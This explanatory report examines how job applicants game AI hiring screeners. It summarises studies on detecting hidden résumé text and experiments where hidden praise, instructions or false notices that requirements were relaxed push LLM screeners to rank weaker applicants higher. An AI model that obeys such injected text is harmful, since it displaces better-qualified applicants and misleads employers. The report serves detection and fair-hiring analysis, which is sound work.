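# How job applicants game AI résumé and interview screeners, and what it does to fair hiring

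## How do automated screeners judge an applicant?

Employers that receive more applications than their staff can read often use a screener, which is software that filters, scores or ranks applicants before a person decides. Screeners usually run inside an applicant tracking system (ATS), the software an employer uses to receive, search and sort applications. Older screeners match words and apply fixed rules, while newer ones may use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can read, write and score documents. Some employers also use software to score interviews.

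Gaming a screener means changing an application or answer to raise its score without becoming better suited to the job. Applicants' methods range from repeating the job advert's wording to reading out answers that software supplies during an interview. How well these methods work depends on how the screener calculates the score and whether anyone checks the result.

### From upload to recruiter

*Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a guide from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes how automated screening usually works. The employer's system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters the application. A low enough score can lead to rejection before a recruiter opens the file.

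The application form often filters out some applicants first. In the ICO's *Key findings*, drawn from talks with over 30 employers, the regulator describes yes-or-no "kill questions" that ask whether the applicant has the right to work in the country and holds a qualification the job requires. A wrong answer ends the application. This takes no AI, which matters for interpreting the surveys discussed later that ask employers whether "AI" rejects people.

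Next the software extracts the résumé's text from the file, dropping most of the formatting. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) shows one résumé before and after this step. A person would see a page with headings and columns, while the screener gets plain text plus fields for skills, experience and education, which the parser (the program that extracts the text) has filled in. The skills field for that résumé has 24 entries, with "Machine Learning" and "ML" listed as separate skills. The parser also removes the name, location and phone number.

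So the recruiter and the screener work from different versions of the résumé. Applicants can exploit this difference by adding hidden text, which software extracts from the file but a human reader does not see.

Keyword and rule filters then run on the extracted text and fields. Enhancv, a company that sells résumé tools, gives two examples: reject if the match score is under 75%, or reject if the résumé shows fewer than seven of ten required technical skills. An applicant can easily pass or fail such rules on wording alone. Our analyst could fail by writing "forecasting" where the employer asked for "predictive modelling".

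Similarity matching is meant to fix that. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The screener compares the résumé's list *r* with the job advert's list *j*, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(*r*, *j*) = (*r* · *j*) / (‖*r*‖ ‖*j*‖)

The screener ranks applicants by score and passes on the top *n*. For *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed several companies that use LLMs to hire, then built a test version of such a pipeline. When they changed only the first name on a top-five résumé to one associated with another race or gender, the résumé fell out of the top five nearly half the time, averaged over four embedding models. Changes with no demographic meaning, such as a few typos or lost line breaks, sometimes displaced résumés about as often. Many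 résumés for the same job have nearly equal scores, so a small change can reorder them. The effect shrank with a longer shortlist, but even at the top 100, every model dropped more than 12% of the altered résumés.

An LLM may follow the matching step or replace it. Anzenberg and colleagues gave each model the résumé, the job description and a list of criteria (relevant experience, industry, skills, seniority, job titles, education) and asked for step-by-step reasoning and a numeric score. Most of the models cost about $8 to $12 per thousand résumés, far less than paying a recruiter to read them. Commercial products work similarly. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a Greenhouse feature that scores applicants against required and "nice-to-have" qualifications, and LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, which evaluates profiles and résumés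 against the recruiter's specification. In the pipeline that Seshadri and colleagues tested, an LLM also summarizes each shortlisted résumé, and a busy recruiter may read only the summary.

Finally, a person is supposed to review the screener's results. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of a hiring manager who sees every candidate marked red, amber or green. She is trained to review them all, but she reads the greens and some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator counts those red rejections as automated decisions even though she clicked the button, and it frequently saw evidence of this pattern among the employers it spoke to.

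### Interviews

Employers use software in interviews in three ways. One is the recorded interview, in which the applicant answers set questions with no interviewer present. The software transcribes the recording and scores the transcript for skills and competencies. Some tools also predict personality type from the language, tone and content of speech, according to the ICO. The ICO saw no employer using emotion detection on video.

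A live interview with an AI voice has no human on the other end either, but the software asks questions and can follow up on the answers. This seems to be uncommon so far, at least in Germany. Randstad (2025), a staffing company that surveys German HR managers with the ifo Institute, found that about 6% of the firms using AI in recruiting let chatbots conduct interviews, though that figure does not separate voice from text.

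The remaining type is the ordinary video call, in which a person asks the questions and judges the applicant. There may be no automated screener, although some employers run the transcript through scoring software afterwards. The video call is still relevant because the applicant is at a computer and can have other software running, while the interviewer sees only what the camera shows.

### How many employers do this?

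Popular statistics mix together employers that have an ATS, employers that use AI to rank applicants, and employers whose software rejects people nobody has looked at.

Anzenberg and colleagues cite a familiar 2019 figure that over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use some form of automation in recruitment. A company can count as using automation even if its ATS is only a searchable database and doesn't score applicants.

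Castleman and colleagues repeat a claim that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" rely on AI tools to filter and rank applicants, but AI ranking is much rarer than that. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in any business function from November 2025 to January 2026. The share was about 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Some respondents may not know that software they bought includes AI, but a very large number would have to be unaware of it to explain the gap between 18% and 90%.

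The Census figure also depends on weighting, and rises to 32% when firms are counted by how many people they employ. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares the Census survey with an Atlanta Fed survey that gives 78%, also weighted by employment, so weighting explains only part of the spread in estimates.

Surveys of HR departments give estimates in between. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, found in December 2025 that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with 5,000 or more employees, 60% used it in HR. These figures are unweighted and come from SHRM's own panel. HR.com's *Future of Recruitment Technologies 2025-26* (2025) puts AI use in recruitment higher, with 49% of organisations using it to some extent and 14% extensively.

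But "AI in recruiting" often means writing job adverts. Randstad found that among German firms using AI in recruiting, 70% used it to draft job postings, 33% to analyse CVs and questionnaires, and 31% to make a preliminary selection. If American firms split the same way, SHRM's 27% would mean that just under one in ten organisations use AI to pre-select applicants. This is a rough estimate that combines surveys from two countries, and the share would be higher among large employers. Polls by companies that sell résumé help give much higher figures. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* reports a Resume.org poll in which 57% of companies used AI in hiring and 79% of those used it to review résumés, or about 45% of all companies.

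Estimates of how often AI rejects applicants without human review vary widely. Enhancv interviewed a small sample of 25 American recruiters and found two whose systems rejected people based on content or match score; the rest mostly used scores to decide whom to read first. ClearanceJobs' *Recruiters Reveal ATS Doesn't Kill Your Resume, It's Overwhelming Volume* (2026), which covers that study, notes that the popular rejection statistic rarely comes with evidence. In a larger survey by the résumé-builder company Resume Genius, covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 19% of hiring managers said AI screens out some candidates under rules that humans set, and 6% said it can advance or reject people with limited human review. But WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports a poll by another résumé-builder company,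 MyPerfectResume, in which 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before any human review. In Britain, the ICO cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment staff in which 37% had fully automated their rejections.

The 6%, 37% and 65% figures measure different things. A manager who thinks of kill questions will probably answer yes to the broad version of the question, and one who thinks of an LLM acting alone will answer no. The manager in the red-amber-green case would truthfully say that a human reviews everyone. It seems that only a minority of employers let software reject applicants on résumé content with no human involved, but that a low score often has the same effect.

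### From tailoring to impersonation

The mildest response to a screener is honest tailoring, in which the applicant picks out the experience that fits the job and describes it in the advert's own words. Career advisers openly recommend it. It strictly counts as gaming, because it raises the applicant's score without making them better at the job. It can also make the score more accurate, because a screener might otherwise miss a qualified analyst who wrote "forecasting" where the advert used a different term.

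AI polishing goes a step further, with the applicant having an LLM rewrite true material or draft the whole application from it. The next step is hidden text, which can be hidden keywords (lists of skills, experience or job requirements) or a hidden instruction that tells an AI screener what to conclude. The interview equivalent is undisclosed live help, including the live answer assistant, software that listens to the questions and shows the applicant answers in real time. False claims about jobs or degrees go further still, as does impersonation, where somebody else sits the interview or the applicant uses another person's identity.

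Nobody seriously defends the last two, but people disagree about polishing. Of 538 German HR managers surveyed by Randstad, 55% took a critical view of applications that were obviously made with AI but still checked the content, 21% said it made no difference, 17% had not decided, and 6% rejected such applications. Firms with fewer than 50 employees rejected them most often, at 9%, compared with 3% of the largest firms. An applicant therefore can't know which rule applies. Many employers write their job adverts with the same tools, so they can't easily object to all AI polishing, though an employer who wanted a sample of the applicant's own writing has a fair complaint.

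Hidden keywords are harder to defend, even when the applicant really has the skills. Defenders argue that the hidden list only corrects a crude filter, but the applicant could list those skills on the visible page, and hiding them keeps the recruiter from questioning them. This defence doesn't apply to hidden instructions, which describe no skill. The objection to live help rests mostly on its being undisclosed, since using notes or an AI tool isn't deceptive if the employer allows it.

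### How good are LLM screeners when nobody is gaming?

Judging how gaming affects a screener requires knowing how well the screener works without it. Castleman and colleagues tested this with pairs of résumés in which the better one was known in advance. They collected 186 job descriptions from Greenhouse and used an LLM to separate the required qualifications from the preferred ones. From these they generated a basic résumé with exactly the required qualifications, a weaker version missing one, two or three of them, and a stronger version that added one, two or three preferred qualifications. The better résumé in each pair has everything the other has and more, so no reasonable reader could prefer the other.

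Nine LLMs compared the pairs, and each could choose either résumé or abstain. The score, which the researchers call criterion validity, is the share of pairs in which the model chose the stronger résumé. Random choice without abstaining would score 0.5. Two LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) generated separate sets of résumés, so the first two columns below give two scores each. The last column gives scores from a smaller check on real, anonymised software-engineering résumés from Reddit, averaged over all three gap sizes.

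| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Real résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.66 |
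| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.43 |

The better models almost always choose correctly when one candidate is clearly stronger, but they make more mistakes when the candidates are close, as they are in competitive hiring. Llama 3.3 70B scored worse than a coin toss, but 94% of its errors were abstentions, similar to the median model's 93%. On the real résumés, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never preferred the weaker candidate; when they erred, they nearly always abstained because they saw no difference. Only Llama 3.1 8B made most of its errors by choosing the wrong person. This is somewhat reassuring, but an employer that needs a ranked list still has to break the ties.

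In the opposite test, the researchers paired reworded résumés that had equal qualifications but different demographic cues, so the right response was to abstain. For software-engineering jobs, GPT-5 abstained in 98% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. When models did pick a winner, they sometimes gave a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. Applicants can exploit a screener that chooses between equal candidates on such grounds.

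All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger, newer ones generally did better, so current models would probably score higher. The test is also easier than real hiring, where one candidate rarely has all of another's qualifications and more. For example, one may have the degree while the other has the experience. Anzenberg and colleagues tested general-purpose LLMs on roughly 10,000 real pairings of candidates with jobs and found AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 0.5. A model that the researchers trained on hiring data reached 0.85, but they work for Eightfold, which makes it.

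Neither study measures how well a screening score predicts job performance, which is the kind of validity that matters most to an employer. Castleman and colleagues tested whether a model could identify the longer list of qualifications. In the Eightfold data, a "successful" candidate is one who reached an on-site interview, received an offer or was hired, so a high score there means agreement with recruiters, whether or not they chose well.

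## How many applicants hide text in their résumés, and how is it found?

Applicants hid keywords in résumés long before LLMs read them. ERE's *Still Using Keyword Searches to Find Applicants?* (2001), an article for recruiters, describes a human resources director at a large healthcare organisation who thought her applicant tracking system was broken because the same five applicants ranked highest whatever keywords she searched for. She couldn't see many of those words on their résumés because they were in white type on a white page. Two other recruiters searched their own databases and found similar cases. The writer thought the practice was still uncommon but expected it to spread in a weak job market.

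A keyword search only checks whether a word occurs in the file, so a long enough list of keywords will match nearly any search. Some applicants left their lists visible. *Keyword Spam Newest Resume Faux Pas* (Perelman, 2007) describes blocks of words at the end of résumés, including one with 117 keywords that listed both "online" and "on-line". The recruiter who posted that list doubted that the applicant was qualified for everything on it.

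White text in résumés was back in the news when Schneier (2023), in *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font*, summarised a Washington Post report on it. He wasn't sure it would get anyone a job, since employers would eventually notice the missing skills. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Job seekers are using tricks like the ‘white font’ hack*, also describes it as an old trick that resurfaced with AI screening, and quotes a staffing executive who thought it still worked a little.

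Hidden instructions are newer, because they only work on a screener that can follow them. They became popular in 2025 through TikTok videos and Reddit forums, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. Security researchers call this prompt injection, text placed in a document to steer the AI that reads it. Some résumé studies also use the term for hidden keywords, which has caused confusion about how common hidden instructions are.

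### Finding text that a reader can't see

Most of the solid evidence comes from one study, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which searched 196,682 real résumés for hidden text. hireEZ, a recruiting-software company, supplied the résumés after removing names and contact details, and was also a partner in the research. One of the researchers, Tianlong Chen, was hireEZ's chief AI scientist while the company collected the data, according to *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article.

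The researchers built two detectors, and hireEZ now uses both in its products. They call one the Hybrid Cascade Detector. It begins with fixed visual rules, which need no AI, and looks at four properties of each piece of text in the PDF:

- the size of the font
- the distance between the text's colour and the background's
- how much the brightness of the pixels varies across the area where the text should appear
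- how much of that area has any visible ink

Colour distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, with the red, green and blue values as coordinates:

*d* = √((*R*₁ − *R*₂)² + (*G*₁ − *G*₂)² + (*B*₁ − *B*₂)²)

Each value runs from 0 to 255, so on a white page black text has a distance of about 442 and white text a distance of 0. The pixel and ink checks use the page as it would appear on a screen, so they can also catch text that is invisible for other reasons, such as transparency.

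Most résumés trigger none of these rules and pass as clean. Roughly 2% go on to a second stage, where an LLM (GPT-5 in the study) reads only the suspicious excerpts. It classifies each one as either an attempt to manipulate a screener or an accident, such as text left over from file conversion. One manipulative excerpt is enough to flag the résumé.

The other detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, has no fixed rules. It turns each page into an image, which shows what a person would see, and separately extracts the text, as a screener would. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then looks for extracted text that is missing from the image and judges whether somebody hid it on purpose. The detector can catch hiding methods that nobody has written a rule for, but on long documents the model sometimes reports that plainly visible text is missing, an error that fixed rules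 don't make.

#### How reliable are the flags?

The researchers compared the detectors on 62,029 résumés from one of hireEZ's products. They left out about a quarter of that dataset, mainly because the image comparison ran out of time on very long files. They checked samples by hand and counted a flag as correct if the text was really in the file, a reader could hardly see it or not see it at all, and its content looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

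| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Hidden text confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the cascade detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the image comparison flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

These counts give each detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The cascade detector flagged 517 + 276 = 793 résumés. If all of the shared flags and 60% of the others are right, its precision is

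(517 × 1.00 + 276 × 0.60) / 793 = 86.1%

The same calculation for the image comparison gives (517 + 41) / 602, or 92.7%. It is right more often than the cascade detector but finds fewer real cases, about 558 compared with 683.

Many of the cascade detector's false positives came from decorative text in the background colour, watermark fragments, and odd headers and footers. Even at 86% precision, about one in seven flagged applicants has not hidden text to game the screener, which matters a great deal if the employer rejects flagged applicants automatically.

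The cascade detector is much faster and cheaper than the image comparison because its LLM processes only a few short excerpts. It took 1.35 seconds and about $0.0001 per résumé, compared with 24.82 seconds and $0.0134 for the image comparison. Checking the whole collection would take about 75 hours and $20 with the cascade detector, or 1,380 hours and $2,680 with the image comparison. The researchers therefore used only the cascade detector for the full count, and all the rates below come from it.

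#### Why general detectors failed

Zhang and colleagues tested three existing tools for detecting prompt injection on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. PromptArmor found 7 of the 100 and PromptGuard found 5, and roughly half of the résumés each tool flagged were clean. DataSentinel found 87, but only 0.9% of the résumés it flagged had confirmed hidden text, so it must have flagged well over 9,000 of the 10,000, which is almost the same as flagging all of them.

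The tools failed mostly because they look for commands, and most hidden text in résumés contains none. A hidden list of programming languages reads like a visible one. Only its colour, size or position shows that it was hidden, and text extraction discards that information. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of PDFs with hidden prompts, raises the same problem for documents in general, since filters that work on extracted text may lack this evidence. Hidden text is also harder to detect in a long résumé, because a single line is easy to miss in several pages of ordinary text.

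The comparison favors the new detectors. All 100 test cases were résumés that both had already flagged, so they could not have missed any. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much better they are, but a detector that misses more than 90 of 100 confirmed cases still performs poorly.

### What the hireEZ résumés contained

The cascade detector flagged 2,030 of the 196,682 résumés, or 1.03%. The résumés came from two datasets. The matching dataset has 83,277 résumés from hireEZ's applicant-matching product, about 5,000 a month from July 2024 to November 2025, and the detector flagged 993 of them (1.19%). The applicant tracking system (ATS) dataset has 113,405 résumés from several ATS providers, dating from July 2019 to December 2025, and the detector flagged 1,037 of them (0.91%).

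Zhang and colleagues call these rates conservative lower bounds, because the detector may have missed some hidden text. But the detector also flags some résumés that have none. If 86.1% of all the flags are correct, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés contain hidden text, or 0.9% of all the résumés.

Missed cases raise the figure again, by an amount that can't be determined from the study. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no hidden text, but at 95% confidence, up to about 3% of unflagged résumés could still contain it. Three per cent of 61,151 is roughly 1,800, more than twice as many as the two detectors found combined. The true rate in the sample both detectors processed could therefore be anywhere from a little over 1% to about 4%.

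The low end seems more likely, since each detector found most of what the other found. But both depend on ordinary text extraction, so they can miss the same hidden text. The Star mentions an applicant who hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a photo, which a normal text extractor might never reach.

#### A rise in 2024, then a fall

In the ATS dataset, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The matching dataset starts only in mid-2024. Its rate also fell, from around 1.5% to about 1.0% by late 2025, though monthly rates ranged from 0.8% to 1.6%.

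The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall. Both are guesses that the data can't test. The publicity explanation fits the ATS dataset somewhat poorly, because almost all the hidden text there consists of keywords, an older trick. But someone who hears about hidden prompts may well hide keywords instead.

The early rates are also uncertain because the hand checks covered only the matching dataset, where wrong flags came to about 0.18% of all résumés. If the ATS dataset has wrong flags at the same rate, they would make up roughly a quarter of the 0.6–0.8% flagged before 2024.

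The number of affected résumés in the matching product rose even as the rate fell. The researchers estimated this number by multiplying each month's rate by the total number of résumés the product received. Kingery reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025 and describes the trend as accelerating. But if the rate fell by a third over the same period, the product was taking in about ten times as many résumés. That could be because hireEZ gained customers or because applicants sent out more applications. The rise is not evidence that the average applicant became more inclined to hide text, though it does leave somebody with more flagged files to deal with.

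#### Mostly keywords

An LLM classified 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching dataset and 95.7% in the ATS dataset as containing hidden keywords. These were most commonly lists of skills, but some résumés hid invented experience, requirements copied from the job advert, or degrees and certificates.

The remaining 9.5% and 4.3% were hidden instructions, or about 140 résumés in the whole collection (7 in every 10,000). Press coverage has been less precise. Kingery, for instance, writes that at least 1% of résumés contained hidden instructions, which is more than ten times what the study found. The share of hidden instructions is higher in the newer dataset, so they may be becoming more common, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

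About 60% of the hidden instructions combined several known techniques, and about 28% were bare commands. The researchers found no machine-optimised instructions, which security papers often study. To make these, a program searches for a string of characters, often meaningless to a person, that pushes a particular model towards the desired output. Applicants seem to be copying simple ideas from one another.

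Zhang and colleagues suggest that keywords dominate because they are more dependable than hidden commands. A command may be lost when the parser sorts a résumé into fields, while an extra skill goes straight into the skills field. This is plausible, but the study has no data on whether either kind of hidden text helped anyone. The résumés came without hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test live screeners because that could have harmed applicants. Applicants had also been hiding keywords for twenty years before they began hiding commands, which might be enough to explain why keywords are more common.

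#### Who does it?

The differences between education levels are small. In the matching dataset, the rate was 1.26% for people with a master's degree and 1.07% for those with a bachelor's. In the ATS dataset, the rates were 1.14% and 0.95%. PhD holders had the lowest rates, 0.56% and 0.57%, but these are based on seven flagged résumés in one dataset and five in the other. With seven cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.15%, which includes the bachelor's rate.

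In the matching dataset, the rate peaked at 1.40% (48 résumés) among people with 15 to 20 years of experience. It was about 0.8% in both datasets for people with more than 20 years. The other experience groups in the ATS dataset hardly differed. By job level, entry-level and executive applicants had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest. The researchers attribute this to pressure at both ends of a career, a plausible explanation but one made after seeing the results. They also found slightly higher rates in Asia and Europe than in North America (1.29% and 1.23% against 1.01% in the matching dataset) and advise caution about the reasons.

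Technology and media had by far the most flagged résumés of any industry, 279 and 180 in the two datasets, but mainly because so many applicants work there. Its rates of about 1.26% and 1.04% were close to average. Marketing and project management had above-average rates in both datasets. The highest rates were in fields such as entertainment, real estate, and arts and design, but the counts there are too small to rely on. False positives may also inflate the rate for arts and design, because designers are probably more likely than accountants to have decorative text in their files, which the detector can flag by mistake.

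The study measures how many résumés contain hidden text but doesn't identify who put it there. Chen told Kingery that some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it already contained hidden text. The number of applicants who knowingly hide text could therefore be somewhat lower.

### Why do other sources report 10% or 41%?

Two other figures are much higher. ManpowerGroup, a large staffing company, told the New York Times in October 2025 that it finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI. A month later, *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a survey announcement from the ATS maker Greenhouse, reported that 41% of American job seekers admit to hiding text. Greenhouse had also given the New York Times an estimate of 1% from its own platform.

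| Figure | What it counts | Where the data come from | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | Résumés with text that appears deliberately hidden | 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, 2019–2025 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 1% | Résumés containing a "trick" | Greenhouse's platform, first half of 2025 | The Star |
| About 10% | Résumés with hidden text | Résumés that ManpowerGroup scans with AI | The Star |
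| 41% | People who say they have hidden text | Survey of 1,200 US job seekers | Greenhouse |
| 22% | Hiring managers who say they have caught it | Survey of US hiring managers | Greenhouse |

ManpowerGroup's 10% amounts to around 100,000 résumés a year. Later in October, its head of AI, Max Leaming, narrowed the claim in an interview with the Independent. He said the 10% applies to résumés scanned by a new system called Sophie, and that the share across all of the company's résumés is probably a "single digit percentage" (Dodds, 2025, *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*). That could mean anything from 1% to 9%, so the overall figure may not conflict with the hireEZ study.

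Sophie's 10% may be higher partly because the system uses a looser definition of hidden text, but neither article describes how it separates deliberate hiding from a conversion glitch. A looser definition probably isn't the full explanation, because only about 2% of hireEZ's résumés set off even the visual rules, before the LLM had cleared any of them. ManpowerGroup may also receive different résumés. Leaming told Dodds that recruiters and résumé-sending services might be adding the text, and a single such service could put the same hidden list into thousands of files. Leaming was also promoting a screening system, and a high count makes it look effective.

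The 41% is much harder to reconcile with the other figures. It counts people, while the 1% counts files, so someone who hid text in one of fifty applications would still be included in the 41%. But if 41% of applicants hide text and everyone sends the same number of applications, 1% of files would contain hidden text only if those applicants used it in about one application in 40. Someone who has prepared such a résumé would presumably send it more often than that. If so, both figures could be right only if detectors missed nearly all hidden text, and the hand checks on the hireEZ files make that very unlikely, at least for text that ordinary extraction can reach.

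Many respondents probably understood the question more broadly. Greenhouse describes the tactic as "prompt injections, hidden text designed to bypass AI filters", and a job seeker who has copied phrases from the advert or typed prompts into ChatGPT might think that description includes what they did. In the same survey, 36% said they had used AI to change their appearance, voice or background in a video interview, which is easier to believe if it includes people who blurred the room behind them.

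The sources also disagree about how common the tactic is in particular fields. *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’* (Paoli, 2025) reports that it was most common in IT, at 65%, and in banking or finance, at 54%. In the hireEZ files, the rate among people who work in IT was at or only slightly above the average of about 1%. Dodds reports that Greenhouse's platform data showed higher rates for technology, cryptocurrency and cybersecurity jobs, but the overall rate was 1%.

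All three companies sell hiring services or software and benefit when employers worry about deceptive applicants. Greenhouse markets its platform as a way to tell which applicants are real, and hireEZ offers detectors. Their numbers could still be right, and the two 1% estimates are more credible than the rest because they come from counting files on separate platforms. However, only the hireEZ researchers have published their method. They have also released their code, but privacy rules and contracts prevent them from releasing the résumés, so nobody else can repeat the count on the same data.

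Twenty-two percent of hiring managers say they have caught hidden prompts, which is consistent with 1% of résumés containing hidden text. At that rate, if the software reveals the text every time, a manager who looks at 25 résumés has a 22% chance of seeing at least one that contains it.

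## Does hidden text change an AI screener's ranking?

Hidden text often changes an AI screener's ranking in laboratory tests. One added sentence can move a résumé from the middle of the ranking to the top, but the effect depends heavily on which LLM does the ranking, what the text contains and how many other applicants have added the same thing. Recruiters mostly say the trick fails, and no study has measured whether it works in live hiring.

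### One altered résumé among ten

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two LLMs a job advert for an IT support specialist and ten synthetic résumés, and asked for a strict ranking from 1 (best) to 10. The advert required five years' experience, which all ten applicants had. The researchers then added a sentence to one résumé and asked again. The sentence either praised the applicant or instructed the model to put the applicant above everyone else. Neither version mentioned a new skill or job. The models received plain text, so it made no difference whether a person could have seen the sentence on the page.

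The researchers used two measures. The first is rank gain:

rank gain = rank without the added sentence − rank with it

The second is the success rate, the share of rounds in which the rank gain is above zero.

Suppose five applicants with ten years' experience rank 1st to 5th, and five with five years' experience rank 6th to 10th. The applicant in 8th place adds an instruction and moves up to 2nd. The rank gain is 8 − 2 = 6, and the round counts as a success. The six people who were 2nd to 7th each drop one place. If the employer interviews the top five, the person who was 5th loses an interview to someone with half the experience. If the altered résumé ranks 1st and 8th in two more rounds, the three gains are 6, 7 and 0, for an average of 4.3 and a success rate of two in three.

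The table shows the real averages over 100 rounds, with each résumé taking a turn as the altered one. Success rates are in brackets.

| Pool | Altered résumé | Model | Praise | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal applicants | Any | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 places (86%) | 4.1 places (85%) |
| Ten equal applicants | Any | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Five stronger, five weaker | A stronger one | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) |
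| Five stronger, five weaker | A weaker one | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| Five stronger, five weaker | A stronger one | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Five stronger, five weaker | A weaker one | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Ten equal résumés have an average rank of 5.5, so hidden text can raise a résumé by at most 4.5 places on average. The success rate can't exceed 90%, because one résumé in ten is already first. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to both limits with either hidden sentence. Praise rarely improved a résumé's rank with GPT-4o-mini. The average gain of 0.6 places is a little misleading, because only 7% of the altered résumés rose at all, and those must have climbed more than eight places on average.

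When a weaker résumé contained a hidden instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 usually ranked it above all five applicants with twice the experience. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker applicants can "occasionally" overtake stronger ones, which seems to understate this result considerably. The five weaker résumés had an average starting rank of 8th at worst, the average of places 6 to 10. The altered résumé rose 6.5 places on average, so its average final rank was 1.5 or better. Hidden praise raised weaker résumés in only 41% of rounds, but by at least seven places on average when it did.

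#### What happens when everyone does it?

Places in a ranking are limited, so the gain has to shrink as more applicants add the text. If *m* of ten equal résumés contain it and take the top *m* places, their average rank goes from 5.5 to (*m* + 1)/2, and their average gain is

5.5 − (*m* + 1)/2 = (10 − *m*)/2

That is 4.5 places for one altered résumé, 2.5 for five, and nothing for ten.

Under DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate fell to nearly zero once about eight of the ten résumés contained the text. Crowding at the top explains only part of this, because with eight altered résumés, about two in three would still start below an unaltered one they could overtake. The model seems to have given little weight to a sentence that nearly every résumé contained. GPT-4o-mini showed the same decline with instructions, while praise had little effect on it however many résumés contained it.

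In the experiment, hidden text produced the largest gains when few other résumés contained it. This is the case in real applicant pools, where about 1% of résumés contain hidden text. However, the researchers didn't test hidden keywords, the most common kind.

The experiment also used one advert and one prompt, and it measured quality only by years of experience. It ranked all ten résumés together, but many commercial screeners score each résumé separately. A claim to be better than the other applicants may count for less when résumés are scored that way.

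### Which kinds of text work best?

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested more kinds of text on more models. They had each model classify 150 pairings of real LinkedIn profiles with job postings as not a match, a potential match or a strong match. A manipulation succeeded if it raised the classification by at least one level. They tried four kinds of text in four positions: the beginning and end of the "About" section, fields such as name or current job, and the end of the résumé. They used nine models, some at two reasoning settings, for twelve set-ups in all.

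The medians below are calculated from the rates for each set-up, averaged over the four positions.

| Hidden text | Median success rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the job posting | 11% | 7% | 94% |
| An instruction to rate the candidate highly | 22% | 8% | 92% |
| Invented work experience | 31% | 17% | Over 99% |
| A false notice that the employer has relaxed the requirements | 67% | 33% | Over 99% |

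The false notice probably works so well because it changes what the model compares the candidate's weaknesses with, rather than the weaknesses themselves. No position in the résumé was best on every model. The end had the highest rate in only four of the twelve set-ups, although Mu and colleagues conclude that it is consistently the most effective.

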